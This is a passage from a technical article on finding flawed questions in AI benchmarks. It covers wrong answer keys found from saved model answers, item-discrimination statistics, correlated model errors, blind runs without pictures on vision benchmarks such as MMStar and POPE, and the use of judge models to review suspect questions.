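The label was wrong for 86% of the suspects and for 3% of the controls that the auditor could decide. The low rate among controls suggests that the 86% isn't the result of an auditor that rejects labels too readily. The share of unclear questions was 13% in both groups, so near-unanimous opposition to the label seems to pick out wrong labels but not unclear pictures. This makes sense because an unclear picture is more likely to divide the models.

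An AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the models whose answers it checks. To test for this, a person checked a small sample, again without seeing the labels. Excluding cases the person could not decide, they confirmed 24 of 27 flagged errors, and all 8 in a separate sample from POPE. If about nine in ten of the 722 judgements are right, roughly 650 suspects have wrong labels, or 78% of the total. Several of the POPE errors were ambiguous rather than plainly wrong, such as a dining table hidden under plates.

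A yes/no question has only one answer that differs from the key, so all models marked wrong give the same answer. Agreement among three of them means little, because three models guessing independently at random would all disagree with the key one time in eight. But if thirty models guessed this way, 27 or more would disagree with the key on only about four questions in a million.

In free-text benchmarks, an answer that recurs but is not in the key may be a second right answer. *The Shared Word* (2026) tests models on Dutch word puzzles in which one word has to fit three clues. The experiments produced 18,866 different answers outside the key, too many to read. The team first reviewed those from a few models, but realised that this was unfair to the others. They then reviewed every remaining answer that occurred at least six times, added to the key those that fitted all three clues, and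 rescored every model.

### The votes split between two answers

If a question has several right answers, models that can answer it correctly may split between those answers. Models that are guessing should spread over more of the options. So if twelve models answer a question with four options, a split of six, six, zero and zero is a stronger sign of several right answers than a split of three for each option.

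A tempting wrong option can produce the same split, so it helps to check which models chose each answer. If the six best models chose the key and the six worst chose B, the question is probably sound and B is the tempting wrong option. If a mix of strong and weak models chose each answer, the question is more likely to be ambiguous. This signal is weak on yes/no questions, because guessing also produces an even split.

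Disagreement among models appears to be a less useful signal than agreement. Claude Opus 5.5 faulted only 13% of the medical questions on which the leading models disagreed, although that set includes every kind of disagreement, not just even splits. These questions are still worth checking because they can decide close comparisons. Removing all 125 faulted questions from the medical tests did not change the order of the twelve models, but it might on a benchmark where the models' scores are closer.

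### Weak models do better than strong ones

A model that scores well on the whole benchmark should usually do better on any single question than a model that scores badly. Test designers measure this with item discrimination ("item" is their word for a question). It is the correlation between getting one question right and the total score:

*r* = covariance(*x*, *S*) / (standard deviation of *x* × standard deviation of *S*),

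where *x* is 1 if a model gets the question right and 0 if it does not, and *S* is the model's total score. The result lies between −1 and 1.

Here are the marks of five models on three questions from a benchmark of 100.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 70 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
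| **Discrimination** | **0.87** | **0.00** | **−0.87** | |

For question 1, the average mark is 0.6 and the average total is 70.

1. Subtract the averages. The marks become 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −0.6, and the totals become 20, 10, 0, −10 and −20.
2. Multiply each pair and add the results: 8 + 4 + 0 + 6 + 12 = 30.
3. Square the differences and add them up separately. This gives 1.2 for the marks and 1,000 for the totals.
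4. Divide 30 by the square root of 1.2 × 1,000, which is 34.6. The discrimination is 0.87.

Success on question 2 is unrelated to the total score, as one might expect if two answers are defensible. Only the two weakest models are marked correct on question 3, so its answer key should be checked first.

Question 3 also has the opposite mark to question 1 for every model. A wrong key on a yes/no question turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1, so the discrimination changes sign. The effect is weaker in a multiple-choice question, where strong models choose the true answer and lose the point, while weak models guess and match the wrong key only some of the time. If every model misses the key, all the marks are 0 and the correlation is undefined, so the auditor needs to list those questions separately.

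Five models are too few for a real audit. Five models form ten possible pairs, so if two models get a question right by luck, there is a one in ten chance that they are the two weakest. In a benchmark of 1,500 such questions, that would produce about 150 false alarms.

A simpler version compares models from one family. *Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts an inversion whenever a larger model fails a question that a smaller model from the same family gets right. It compares only within families because models from different developers differ in training data and goals, which makes it less clear which should be stronger. The smaller model can also get a question right by guessing, so one inversion is weak evidence of a flaw. Inversions on the same question in several families are stronger evidence.

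### Three statistics on nine benchmarks

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested discrimination and two related statistics on nine text benchmarks. They used the saved marks of 40 to 91 models per benchmark from HELM, a public leaderboard.

- **Item-total correlation** is item discrimination as defined above.
- **Average tetrachoric correlation** compares a question with every other question. It assumes that a hidden continuous score lies behind each right or wrong mark, estimates how strongly the hidden scores for two questions are related, and averages the result over all pairs that include the question.
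- **The scalability coefficient** adds up a question's covariances with all the others and divides by the amount of variation expected from chance.

All three should be zero or higher if two assumptions hold. One is that a single ability determines how well a model does on the whole benchmark, which is implicit in ranking models by their average score. The other is local independence: among models of equal ability, getting one question right says nothing about getting another right. Truong and colleagues show that the chance of a right answer then follows the Rasch model,

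*P*(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *z*)),

where θ is the model's ability and *z* is the question's difficulty. For every question, this chance rises with ability. Two quantities that both rise with ability can't have a negative covariance, so a clearly negative value means that an assumption has failed or the question is flawed.

For each benchmark, the researchers ranked the questions by tetrachoric correlation and had people with relevant knowledge check the 50 most suspicious. The highest of the nine results was 42 invalid questions out of 50 (84%), a count that includes marking faults. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has many marking faults. For one question with the answer 7 dollars, the marking program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a summary of the work, the Stanford AI Lab reports that people inspected 100 GSM8K questions and found about 30 invalid, more than nine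 in ten of them because of marking faults. An auditor who left out marking faults would get a much lower figure on such a benchmark.

One question in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, rewards weaker models. It asks for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" is slang for a woman. A model should avoid the negative stereotype, but models that didn't recognize the slang wrote about actual birds and scored higher.

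An earlier team had already marked 88 of GSM8K's 997 questions as invalid, so the benchmark could also be used to test how many flaws the statistics find. All three statistics found invalid questions faster than two measures of disagreement between models, but each slowed down after a quick start. They also flagged different questions. Flagging a question if any of the three statistics was suspicious eventually found more flaws than flagging it only if all three were, but it required more checking.

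The results improved as Truong and colleagues added models and developers. They recommend using 60 to 80 models, including large ones, from at least ten organisations.

### What carries over to pictures

The statistics use only right and wrong marks, so an auditor can compute them for picture questions without changes. Their assumptions are harder to transfer, because reading small print, counting objects and solving equations are different abilities, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. Truong and colleagues show that a sound question can have negative correlations if it depends on a different ability from the rest of the benchmark.

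Mohammad and Younis ranked 18 vision-language models twice, first by their errors on questions about random objects and then by how often they reported objects that the scene suggests but that are absent. The correlation between the rankings was −0.15, so a model's rank on one kind of question barely predicted its rank on the other.

On yes/no benchmarks, sound questions with the key "yes" can also correlate negatively with sound questions with the key "no", because a model that tends to answer "yes" gets more points on the first kind and fewer on the second. Among the same 18 models, those that missed fewer visible objects tended to report more absent ones, with a correlation of −0.55. An auditor of POPE should compute discrimination separately for each key and each of the three sets. For MMMU, it makes sense to compute it by subject, although some subjects may have too few questions.

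Local independence is also doubtful when several questions share a picture. POPE has six questions about each picture in each set. If a picture is too dark, models that cope badly with dark pictures may fail several of the six, and the marks on those questions will be related for a reason other than general ability.

Thirty vision-language models may provide far fewer than 30 independent sets of answers. At least half of the models in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* are Qwen models or are built on a Qwen model or architecture. The advice to include ten organisations should therefore take into account who built each underlying language model, as well as who released the vision-language model.

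### Could the models share a mistake?

The main objection to these signals is that models learn from similar data and may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models also share errors on picture questions. On MMStar, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, found 64–74% agreement between pairs of models when both were wrong.

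These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because an answer counts as wrong whenever it differs from the key. If the key is wrong, two models that both know the right answer count as making the same mistake. The MMLU-Redux corrections and the new findings by Yue and Vance add up to 114 wrong keys among their 5,406 questions, or about 2%. Suppose two strong models are both marked wrong on 7% of the questions, including 2% where the key is wrong and both models are right. Even if they agree only by chance on the remaining 5%, their agreement across the full 7% is 52%. For two weaker models that are both marked wrong on 22% of the questions, the figure is 39%. Wrong keys could therefore explain part of the higher agreement among accurate models, but not an average of 60% across all 71 models.

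Using models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate at which two models accept the same false claim into two parts:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both error rates are 10% and the errors are independent, the models share a mistake on 1% of the claims. With a correlation of 0.3, they share a mistake on 3.7%. Gorbett and colleagues read the judgements of 15 models from their internal activity. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, shared mistakes rose slightly. The formula suggests that choosing more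 accurate models can help more than choosing more varied ones.

For an audit, what matters is how many shared mistakes there are compared with wrong keys. Let *f* be the share of questions with a wrong key, *s* the share of those that the signal flags, and *m* the share of the other questions that it flags because the models share a mistake. The share of suspects with a wrong key is then

*fs* / (*fs* + (1 − *f*)*m*).

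Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong keys and the signal flags 40% of them. Of all the questions flagged, 68% have wrong keys if the models share a mistake on 1% of the correctly keyed questions, but only 17% do if the models share a mistake on 10%.

This is why the signal works well on questions that are easy for the models and badly on questions that are too hard for them. Of more than 5,000 MMLU questions, 69 were unanimous disputes, and at most eight of those can be shared mistakes (the six unresolved cases and the two in which the shared answer was also wrong). *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that when eight candidate answers from AI models all agreed, they differed from the key in 13.4% of cases on MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, and in 79% on the much harder MedXpertQA. Those 79% make up about 23% of all MedXpertQA questions. Wrong keys may explain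 a few of these cases, but they are very unlikely to explain so many.

The same work tested whether models would change their shared answer when given retrieved evidence against it. Depending on the benchmark, they changed 14–26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. A shared answer that changes under such evidence is therefore weaker evidence that the key is wrong, but most of the shared wrong answers did not change.

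Models can also agree on a wrong answer because they expect the same things in a scene. For example, they may all report a keyboard on a desk that has none. In 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise and overlooked the detail that had changed. Mohammad and Younis's audit included a good test of whether shared expectations explain the suspects, because some of its questions ask about absent objects in scenes that suggest them. Among the 102 suspects of this type, Claude Opus 5.5 judged the label wrong in 84 cases (82%). Shared expectations therefore don't seem to account for most of the suspects, unless Claude has the same expectations.

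### What the signals miss

In the MMLU comparison, MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 keys, but all twelve models disagreed with the original key on only 34 of those questions. Flagging only questions where every model disagreed with the key would therefore have missed the other 51, or 60%. A lower threshold, such as ten of twelve models, might catch some of these, but no threshold will help if most of the models give the same wrong answer as the key.

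Models can reproduce a wrong key because they learned the same error. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes 59 questions about published texts that later received official corrections. Five models answered them without access to the documents. Of the 127 answers that matched either the original or the corrected text, 57 (45%) matched the error. On three questions, all five models repeated the error. In one of these, about EU rules for plastics that touch food, every model described a mandatory test as optional. If a benchmark took its key from the uncorrected text, all five would be marked correct and no signal would flag the question.

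Models may also have been trained on the benchmark itself. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options of medical questions and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models succeeded about a quarter of the time. Some of these successes may be inference, but others suggest that the models had seen the question in training, possibly with its key. If strong models have memorized a wrong key and weak models have not, the question has high discrimination and looks better than a sound one.

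With pictures, a model can also match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the labeller. For example, POPE's key lists a scooter as a motorcycle. If better models can tell the two vehicles apart and weaker ones can't, the question will have negative discrimination. If all the models confuse them, every model is marked correct and discrimination is undefined. There were 1,448 questions out of 3,076 that all twelve medical models got right, so the signals provide no information about nearly half of that collection.

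Other flaws are also hard to detect from the models' answers. If two options are right and every model chooses the one marked correct, the question looks sound. If no option is right, the models' answers may scatter as they would on any difficult question. Someone who checks only the suspect questions can therefore confirm some flaws but won't know how many remain.

The random controls in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* suggest that the signal can miss many wrong labels. In the group that included POPE, the auditor found wrong labels on 5 of the 92 controls it could decide. At that rate, about 470 of the roughly 8,660 POPE questions that the signal did not flag would have wrong labels, compared with 296 among the flagged ones. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but an auditor should always check some randomly chosen questions along with the suspects.

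## Testing whether a question needs its picture

Most of the signals described so far point to questions that unfairly lower models' scores. A question can also inflate scores if its text is enough to answer it. On a benchmark meant to test vision, such a question is flawed because a correct answer doesn't show that the model understood the picture. An annotator who checks only the answers would miss this flaw, since the key is right and no other option is correct. The usual way to find these questions is to run a model on the benchmark with the pictures removed, which is called a blind run.

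### How the text gives the answer away

A model can answer some questions from world knowledge alone. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* gives an example from an existing benchmark: "What is the capital of Nebraska?" A model that knows the state capitals can answer this without the picture. It would need the picture if the question asked for the capital of the highlighted area instead.

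A model can predict the answers to some other questions because most things of a kind are similar. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How tall is the refrigerator?". Refrigerators don't vary much in height, so a typical figure will usually be close enough.

The text of a question can also contain everything needed to answer it, as in "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?". In longer questions, this can be less obvious. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, includes a question about what created a muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, and what visible evidence supports the answer. Without the picture, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra named a flash flood or mud flow, and listed exposed roots and broken logs as the evidence.

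### Running a model without the pictures

1. Run the model on the benchmark as usual and save its answer to each question.
2. Remove the pictures and run it again with the same questions, options, prompt and settings. Some models won't run without a picture, so give them a plain grey one.
3. Mark both runs with the same program. Count refusals and unreadable replies separately from wrong answers.
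4. Match the two runs question by question, and compare the blind score with the chance score.
5. Repeat the blind run, or use several models, because one correct answer may be luck.

The wording of the prompt can change a model's blind score, so auditors should publish the prompt they used. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that blind scores are markedly lower when models are told that the picture is missing and that they should guess. Without such an instruction, models often describe a picture that isn't there and answer from the description. Mentioning the benchmark's name in the prompt raised their accuracy.

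### From MMStar to newer blind runs

In 2024, the MMStar team ran 22 language models on six benchmarks, using only the text of the questions. Google's Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on MMMU, where the chance score is 22.1%. The team also counted the questions that at least six of eight strong language models answered correctly. These made up 57.2% of ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and 46.2% of AI2D, which asks about science diagrams. If eight models guessed independently among four options, at least six would be right on about 0.4% of questions.

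Filtering with the same eight models then reduced MMStar's pool of 22,401 questions to 11,607, from which experts chose the final 1,500. Language models scored close to chance on MMStar, partly because some of them had been used in the filtering. But Brown and colleagues later got 24.2% from Qwen2-7B, which had not been used, so the filter seems to have worked for other models too.

The MMStar team also tried to measure memorised answers. They compared a vision-language model's score without pictures with the score of the language model inside it, and attributed any increase to test questions in the picture-and-text training data. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without pictures, 1.2 points less than with them. Its language model scored 25.7%, which makes the increase 17.9 points. But the same language model scored 35.1% when its prompt included two worked examples, which the team used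 to reduce refusals and formatting problems. Measured against that score, the increase is 8.5 points, so about half of the 17.9-point increase may have nothing to do with memorised answers.

*MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds questions to benchmarks instead of removing them. On its sample of MMMU questions, GPT-4o scored 54.9% with pictures and 46.1% without. The paper gives three reasons for high blind scores, meaning scores without pictures: questions that don't need the picture, questions that leaked into training data, and educated guesses. Annotators added two questions to each original, one about what the picture shows and one about the knowledge required. A model gets credit only if it answers all three correctly. Under this rule GPT-4o scored 25.1% with pictures and 8.7% without, so its blind score fell from 84% of its score with pictures to 35%. The method requires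 two new questions for every old one, and each new question can have flaws of its own.

Blind scores have risen since. Yuan and colleagues ran five inexpensive recent models on 18 benchmarks and collected eight blind answers per question from each model. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU. Yuan and colleagues removed questions with average blind accuracy above 50% (80% for yes/no questions), which cut 9,465 of the 23,250 questions, or 40.7%. *DatBench*'s blind-run filter removed about 72% of its general category.

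Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks and found that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, without the pictures. Lucky guesses can account for part of this. A model that scores 60% on a four-option test with the pictures and guesses at random without them would still keep 42% of its accuracy. The 70–80% is therefore not the share of questions that can be answered from text alone.

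### Training on the test set

A blind run shows what a model can already answer without the picture, but it may miss patterns that a model could learn. For example, over half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark about videos of rooms, have the answer "2". CV-Bench, which also builds its questions from templates, sometimes asks which of two objects is closer. Books are the answer in 60 of the 64 such questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the answer in none of the 42 that mention one.

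Brown and colleagues therefore advise benchmark designers to train a model on their own test set before they release it. The procedure uses cross-validation, so the model never sees the key to a question before answering it:

1. Split the questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions, options and keys in four of the parts.
3. Test it on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until every part has served as the test.
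5. Compare the result with the same model's score before training.

The test used Qwen2-7B. The model's score on a multiple-choice question was the probability it gave to the option marked correct, and its score on a numerical question depended on how close its answer was to the one marked correct.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7% | 42.7% | +17.9 |
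| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% | +5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |

(The changes come from unrounded scores.)

Before training, the model scored about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench, so an ordinary blind run would have shown little difference between them. Training did not help on MMMU, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice validation questions correctly without pictures, or about 36% after allowing for lucky guesses among four options. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from the model's original training. A stronger text-only model might still find patterns in MMMU that Qwen2-7B missed.

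Models can learn such patterns without access to the test set. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a benchmark of chest X-rays. On separate test questions, it beat the leading vision-language models and, by more than 10% on average, human radiologists.

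Brown and colleagues also tested whether removing predictable questions makes VSI-Bench depend more on vision. They first removed 54% of the questions with hand-written filters that targeted predictable answers. The trained video model's advantage from seeing the videos grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. They then had a program choose the same number of questions to remove, using scores from a simpler statistical model trained on the test set with the same cross-validation. This raised the advantage to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. The hand-written filters had a much smaller effect on most of the other models they tested, so the result is better evidence about models that have learned the patterns than about models in general.

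### Separating reading from looking

A blind run gives one score for each model. It does not separate a model that is good at reading from one that is good at combining text and picture. Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, try to do this with a statistical model of which questions each model gets right. They start from a close relative of the Rasch model:

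*P*(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−*a*(θ − *b*)),

where θ is ability, *b* is difficulty, and *a* controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. They then split ability and difficulty into four parts: a base, a part for the picture, a part for the text, and a "cross-modal" part that applies only when both are present. When the model gets both inputs,

θ = θ_base + θ_picture + θ_text + θ_cross,

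*b* = *b*_base − *b*_picture − *b*_text − *b*_cross.

A blind run has no picture or cross-modal part. Because of the minus signs, *b*_cross measures how much easier a question becomes when picture and text appear together, beyond what each contributes alone.

Suppose *a* is 1, a model has a base ability of 1 and 0.5 for each of the other three parts of its ability, and questions A and B each have a base difficulty of 3. For question A, the text alone removes all 3 points of difficulty. For question B, the picture and text remove them only in combination. With both inputs, the model's ability is 2.5 and the difficulty of each question is 0, so its chance of success is 92% on both. In a blind run, without the picture, its ability is 1.5. The difficulty is still 0 for question A but 3 for question B, so the chances are 82% and 18%, a difference that an ordinary test run would not reveal.

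Fitting the full version, M3IRT, requires models' answers to questions shown with both picture and text, with only the picture, with only the text, and with neither. Uebayashi and colleagues collected these answers from 24 models. On MMMU, the best model had high cross-modal ability, while the second- and third-ranked models relied more on text, a difference that MMMU accuracy alone would not have shown.

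The method can also select questions that need both inputs. Uebayashi and colleagues mixed 900 MMMU questions with 900 faulty ones, made by swapping pictures, texts or everything between questions. When the method selected half of this mixture, 24% of the questions it chose were faulty, compared with the 50% expected from a random choice. But a picture from another question is a cruder fault than most that an auditor will find.

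A comparison with people gave weaker results. Nine crowd workers answered 200 questions from each of three benchmarks, with the picture, the text or both. On SEED-Bench, a collection of general picture questions, the correlation between *b*_cross and people's gain from having both was 0.35. It was 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. Even with both inputs, the workers scored only 41% on MMMU and 23% on MathVista, so these two results are weak evidence about whether the questions need their pictures. They do show that *b*_cross describes how models use the inputs to a question, which may not hold for people.

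### Comparing two runs of MMStar

MMStar is a demanding case for a blind run because its builders had already removed most questions that language models could answer from text. Degtiarev and colleagues ran three models, InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano, on all 1,500 questions with and without the pictures. On 303 questions (20.2%), the models as a group were exactly as accurate without the picture as with it.

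With only three models, zero, one, two or three can be right on a question, so the runs with and without pictures will often tie by chance. We therefore can't conclude that 20.2% of MMStar doesn't need its pictures. A permutation test estimates how often chance ties occur by shuffling the blind results among the questions, which breaks any link between a question's two results, and counting the ties again.

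Here is a toy version with four questions. The numbers show how many of the three models are right.

| Question | With picture | Without picture | Without picture, after one shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real results tie on questions A, C and D, but after this shuffle only D ties. There are 24 ways to arrange the four blind results. Questions A and C each tie in a quarter of them, D ties in half because two of the blind results are zero, and B never ties, so the average is one tie per arrangement. The real data have three, so the excess is two. Only 2 of the 24 arrangements produce three ties, so the *p*-value, the probability of getting that many by chance, is 8.3%.

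The 1,500 questions have too many possible arrangements to list, so Degtiarev and colleagues used 999 random shuffles. They moved the three models' blind results for a question together, which keeps each model's blind accuracy and the similarity between models unchanged. The shuffled data had ties on 17.0% of questions on average, compared with 20.2% in the real data, a difference of 3.2 percentage points, or about 48 questions. None of the shuffles reached 20.2%. The *p*-value is therefore 1 in 1,000, the lowest possible with 999 shuffles, because the real data is counted as one more arrangement.

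The test can't identify the 48 questions, and they may not all be answerable from text. On 164 of the 303 questions, all three models were wrong both with and without the picture, like D in the toy example. The picture made no difference on these shared failures because the models couldn't answer even with it. The questions may be hard, or their answer keys may be wrong. All three models were right both times on only 26 questions. On the other 113, one or two models were right in each run.

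Questions that models fail both with and without the picture can also produce some of the excess ties. A question that is difficult with its picture is probably difficult without it, so scores of zero will tend to be paired more often than after a shuffle. An auditor looking for text-answerable questions could repeat the test and count only ties in which most of the models are right.

### Agreement against the key

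Another signal in the same data is that on 134 questions (8.9%), every readable answer from the run with pictures was the same option, but not the key. All three models gave readable answers to 117 of these questions, and only two did for the other 17. Those 17 are much weaker evidence, because two models guessing at random among four options agree on a wrong one 19% of the time, compared with 5% for three.

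Models also share mistakes. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option far more often than the 26–27% that remained after shuffling. The 134 questions may therefore not all be flawed, and Degtiarev and colleagues leave the decision to human reviewers. An early version of their program copied answer keys into the models' answers, which made models appear to agree with the key and cut the list to 12 questions.

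The two signals peak in different parts of MMStar. The excess of ties is largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6 points), while coarse perception, which covers qualities such as the style or mood of a picture, has fewer ties than expected. This is probably because scientific knowledge or numbers in the text can replace the picture, but knowledge helps less in judging the mood of a photograph.

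Models agree on an answer other than the key most often in fine-grained perception, such as locating or counting objects (14.4% of questions), and coarse perception (11.6%), and less often in mathematics and reasoning (4.4–6.8%). Perception questions may have more wrong keys, since labellers can overlook objects or disagree about a mood, but models may also misread the same pictures in the same way. We can't tell which explanation is right without human checks.

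### Small pools, refusals and yes/no questions

The pool had only three models, and leaving out one at a time raised the share of ties to between 25.5% and 34.4%. The raw share therefore depends as much on the pool as on MMStar. The excess varied less, from 3.6 to 7.7 points, and was statistically significant in every case, so the evidence that it exists is stronger than the evidence for its size.

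The highest of these figures came from leaving out gpt-5-nano, and refusals may be why. Without pictures, 67.5% of gpt-5-nano's replies had no readable option letter, compared with 20.5% for InternVL3-8B and 1.1% for Ristretto-3B. A model that declines to answer gets no point even if the text contains the answer, which can make a question look as if it needs its picture. Not all of the unreadable replies are refusals, since gpt-5-nano answered about 10% of questions in free prose even when it had the pictures. Using a language model instead of a search pattern to read the answers raised the share of ties only from 19.8% to 20.2%.

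The method did not work on yes/no questions. Degtiarev and colleagues tried it on the 951 questions of HallusionBench, whose builders had labelled each one as either depending on its picture or merely supplemented by it. They ranked the questions by how much the picture improved accuracy. In a random pair with one question of each kind, the picture-dependent one ranked higher 49% of the time, no better than chance.

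A model may have a default answer to yes/no questions. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a LLaVA model without pictures answered "no" to all 300 yes/no questions and scored 50%. Judging each question separately by these answers would suggest that those with the key "no" can be answered from their text and those with the key "yes" need their pictures. The stricter 80% threshold that Yuan and colleagues used protects against random guessing, but not against several models that all say "no" by default. Comparing questions with the same wording but different keys is safer. If "Is there a chair in the image?" has the key "yes" for one picture and "no" for another, the text alone can't give both answers.

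### What a correct blind answer leaves open

A model that answers correctly without the picture may have guessed. GPT-6 Astra attempted the 522 tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* three times each without the media. It passed 67 at least once but only 4 all three times. Flipping coins on about 77 two-way questions would give similar results, with 67 passed at least once and about 10 passed every time. Once, the model correctly answered that a rower had passed behind another boat, then answered differently on the next two attempts. Three models can also agree on the right answer by luck. If they all picked letters at random, all three would be right on about 23 of MMStar's 1,500 questions.

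Repeating the run helps rule out lucky guesses but not memorised answers, which a model may give every time. The MMStar team found a question that seemed to require its picture, yet 16 of 22 language models answered it correctly from the text alone, presumably because it was in their training data. Such a question does need its picture, and could still test a model that had not seen the question in training. Rewording the question or reordering its options may help expose memorisation, though a model can sometimes recognise the altered question.

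A question that can be answered from knowledge alone may still suit its benchmark's purpose. MMMU tests expert knowledge as well as vision, so a chemistry question with a decorative diagram can separate models that are good at chemistry from models that aren't. Answering it correctly isn't evidence of good vision, but its answer key is right, and removing it would make MMMU a worse test of chemistry.

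## Checking suspects with a strong model and with people

Saved answers and blind runs identify suspect questions. To confirm a flaw, a reviewer, either a person or a judge model, has to look at the picture, the text, the options and the answer key, and show that the benchmark would misgrade a model that understood the question. Judge models are cheaper and faster than people, so recent audits tend to use one first, but not all of them have a person check its verdicts.

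### A judge model with the last word

*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026) is the paper behind *DatBench*. The team, at the data-curation company DatologyAI, ran 27 models on 33 datasets that cover nine skills. The models are small, with 1 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The team then processed the questions in four steps:

1. Turn multiple-choice questions into free-text ones where possible.
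2. Remove questions that models can answer without the picture.
3. Send questions that all 27 models failed to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and discard those it faults.
4. For a smaller version of the benchmark, select the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones.

In step 1, the model answers in its own words, without seeing the options, and a language model, Qwen3-30B, checks whether the reply means the same as the key. On AI2D, the science-diagram benchmark, this lowered average accuracy from 77.6% to 40.5%. The loss of lucky guesses explains little of the drop. The guessing formula used earlier for GPT-4o, applied with four options, gives an estimate that the models knew about 70% of the answers, so about 30 points of the drop must have another cause. Options help a model rule out answers, and Qwen3-30B may also reject some correct replies.

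Removing a question's options can create a flaw, because the options often show what kind of answer to give. For this reason, the team kept MME-RealWorld and MMBench as multiple choice. For questions that need their options, they rotate the options, following MMBench's rule.

Step 2 removed 54% of all questions. It removes most free-text questions if even one of the 27 models answers correctly without the image. The limit is higher for multiple choice, for example six models for MMBench and MMMU-Pro. These limits are strict, since if 27 models guessed independently among four options, more than six would be right on 53% of the questions. VQA-v2 has a limit of one model even though it includes yes/no questions, which are easy to guess. The filter removed 72% of the general category, which is mostly VQA-v2, and this figure therefore overstates how many of those questions can be answered from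 text.

In step 3, GPT-5.2 receives the picture, the question and the key, and checks whether the question is ambiguous, the key is wrong or the resolution is too low. Any one of these problems is enough to discard the question. The team encourages discarding by telling GPT-5.2 that no current state-of-the-art model could answer the question, although the models that failed had at most 10 billion parameters, and by telling it to mark the key as wrong when in doubt. This is sensible when building a clean benchmark from a large surplus of questions, but it makes the discard rate a poor measure of how many questions are flawed.

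### What the discard rates are shares of

*DatBench* reports its discard rates as shares of all questions, though GPT-5.2 was given only the questions that every model failed. The appendix has the counts for both sets.

| Dataset or category | Questions | Failed by all 27 models | Discarded | Share of all questions | Share of failed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning (category) | 8,462 | 4,153 | 3,560 | 42.07% | 86% |
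| MME-RealWorld, video monitoring | 2,694 | 1,555 | 1,342 | 49.8% | 86% |
| MME-RealWorld, autonomous driving | 5,004 | 2,560 | 2,198 | 43.9% | 86% |
| RealWorldQA | 764 | 38 | 20 | 2.6% | 53% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 855 | 420 | 24.3% | 49% |
| ChartQA Pro | 1,948 | 693 | 335 | 17.2% | 48% |
| VQA-v2 | 214,354 | 2,297 | 1,585 | 0.7% | 69% |
| Grounding (category) | 36,961 | 559 | 328 | 0.89% | 59% |

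(Grounding means locating the object that a phrase describes.)

The spatial-reasoning category consists of the three datasets listed below it. Nearly all its discards come from two parts of MME-RealWorld, so its 42.07% discard rate is little guide to spatial questions in other benchmarks. The paper's introduction gives the same figure for the autonomous-driving part alone, but the appendix gives 43.9%.

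The paper also gives low resolution as the main reason for discarding spatial questions, but its own counts don't support this. GPT-5.2 marked 92% of the discarded questions as ambiguous, 74% as having a wrong answer key and 50% as too low in resolution, often marking a question for more than one reason.

Category averages can hide a bad dataset. MMMU-Pro lost almost a quarter of its questions, but the general category that includes it lost only 0.96%, because VQA-v2 makes up 97% of that category.

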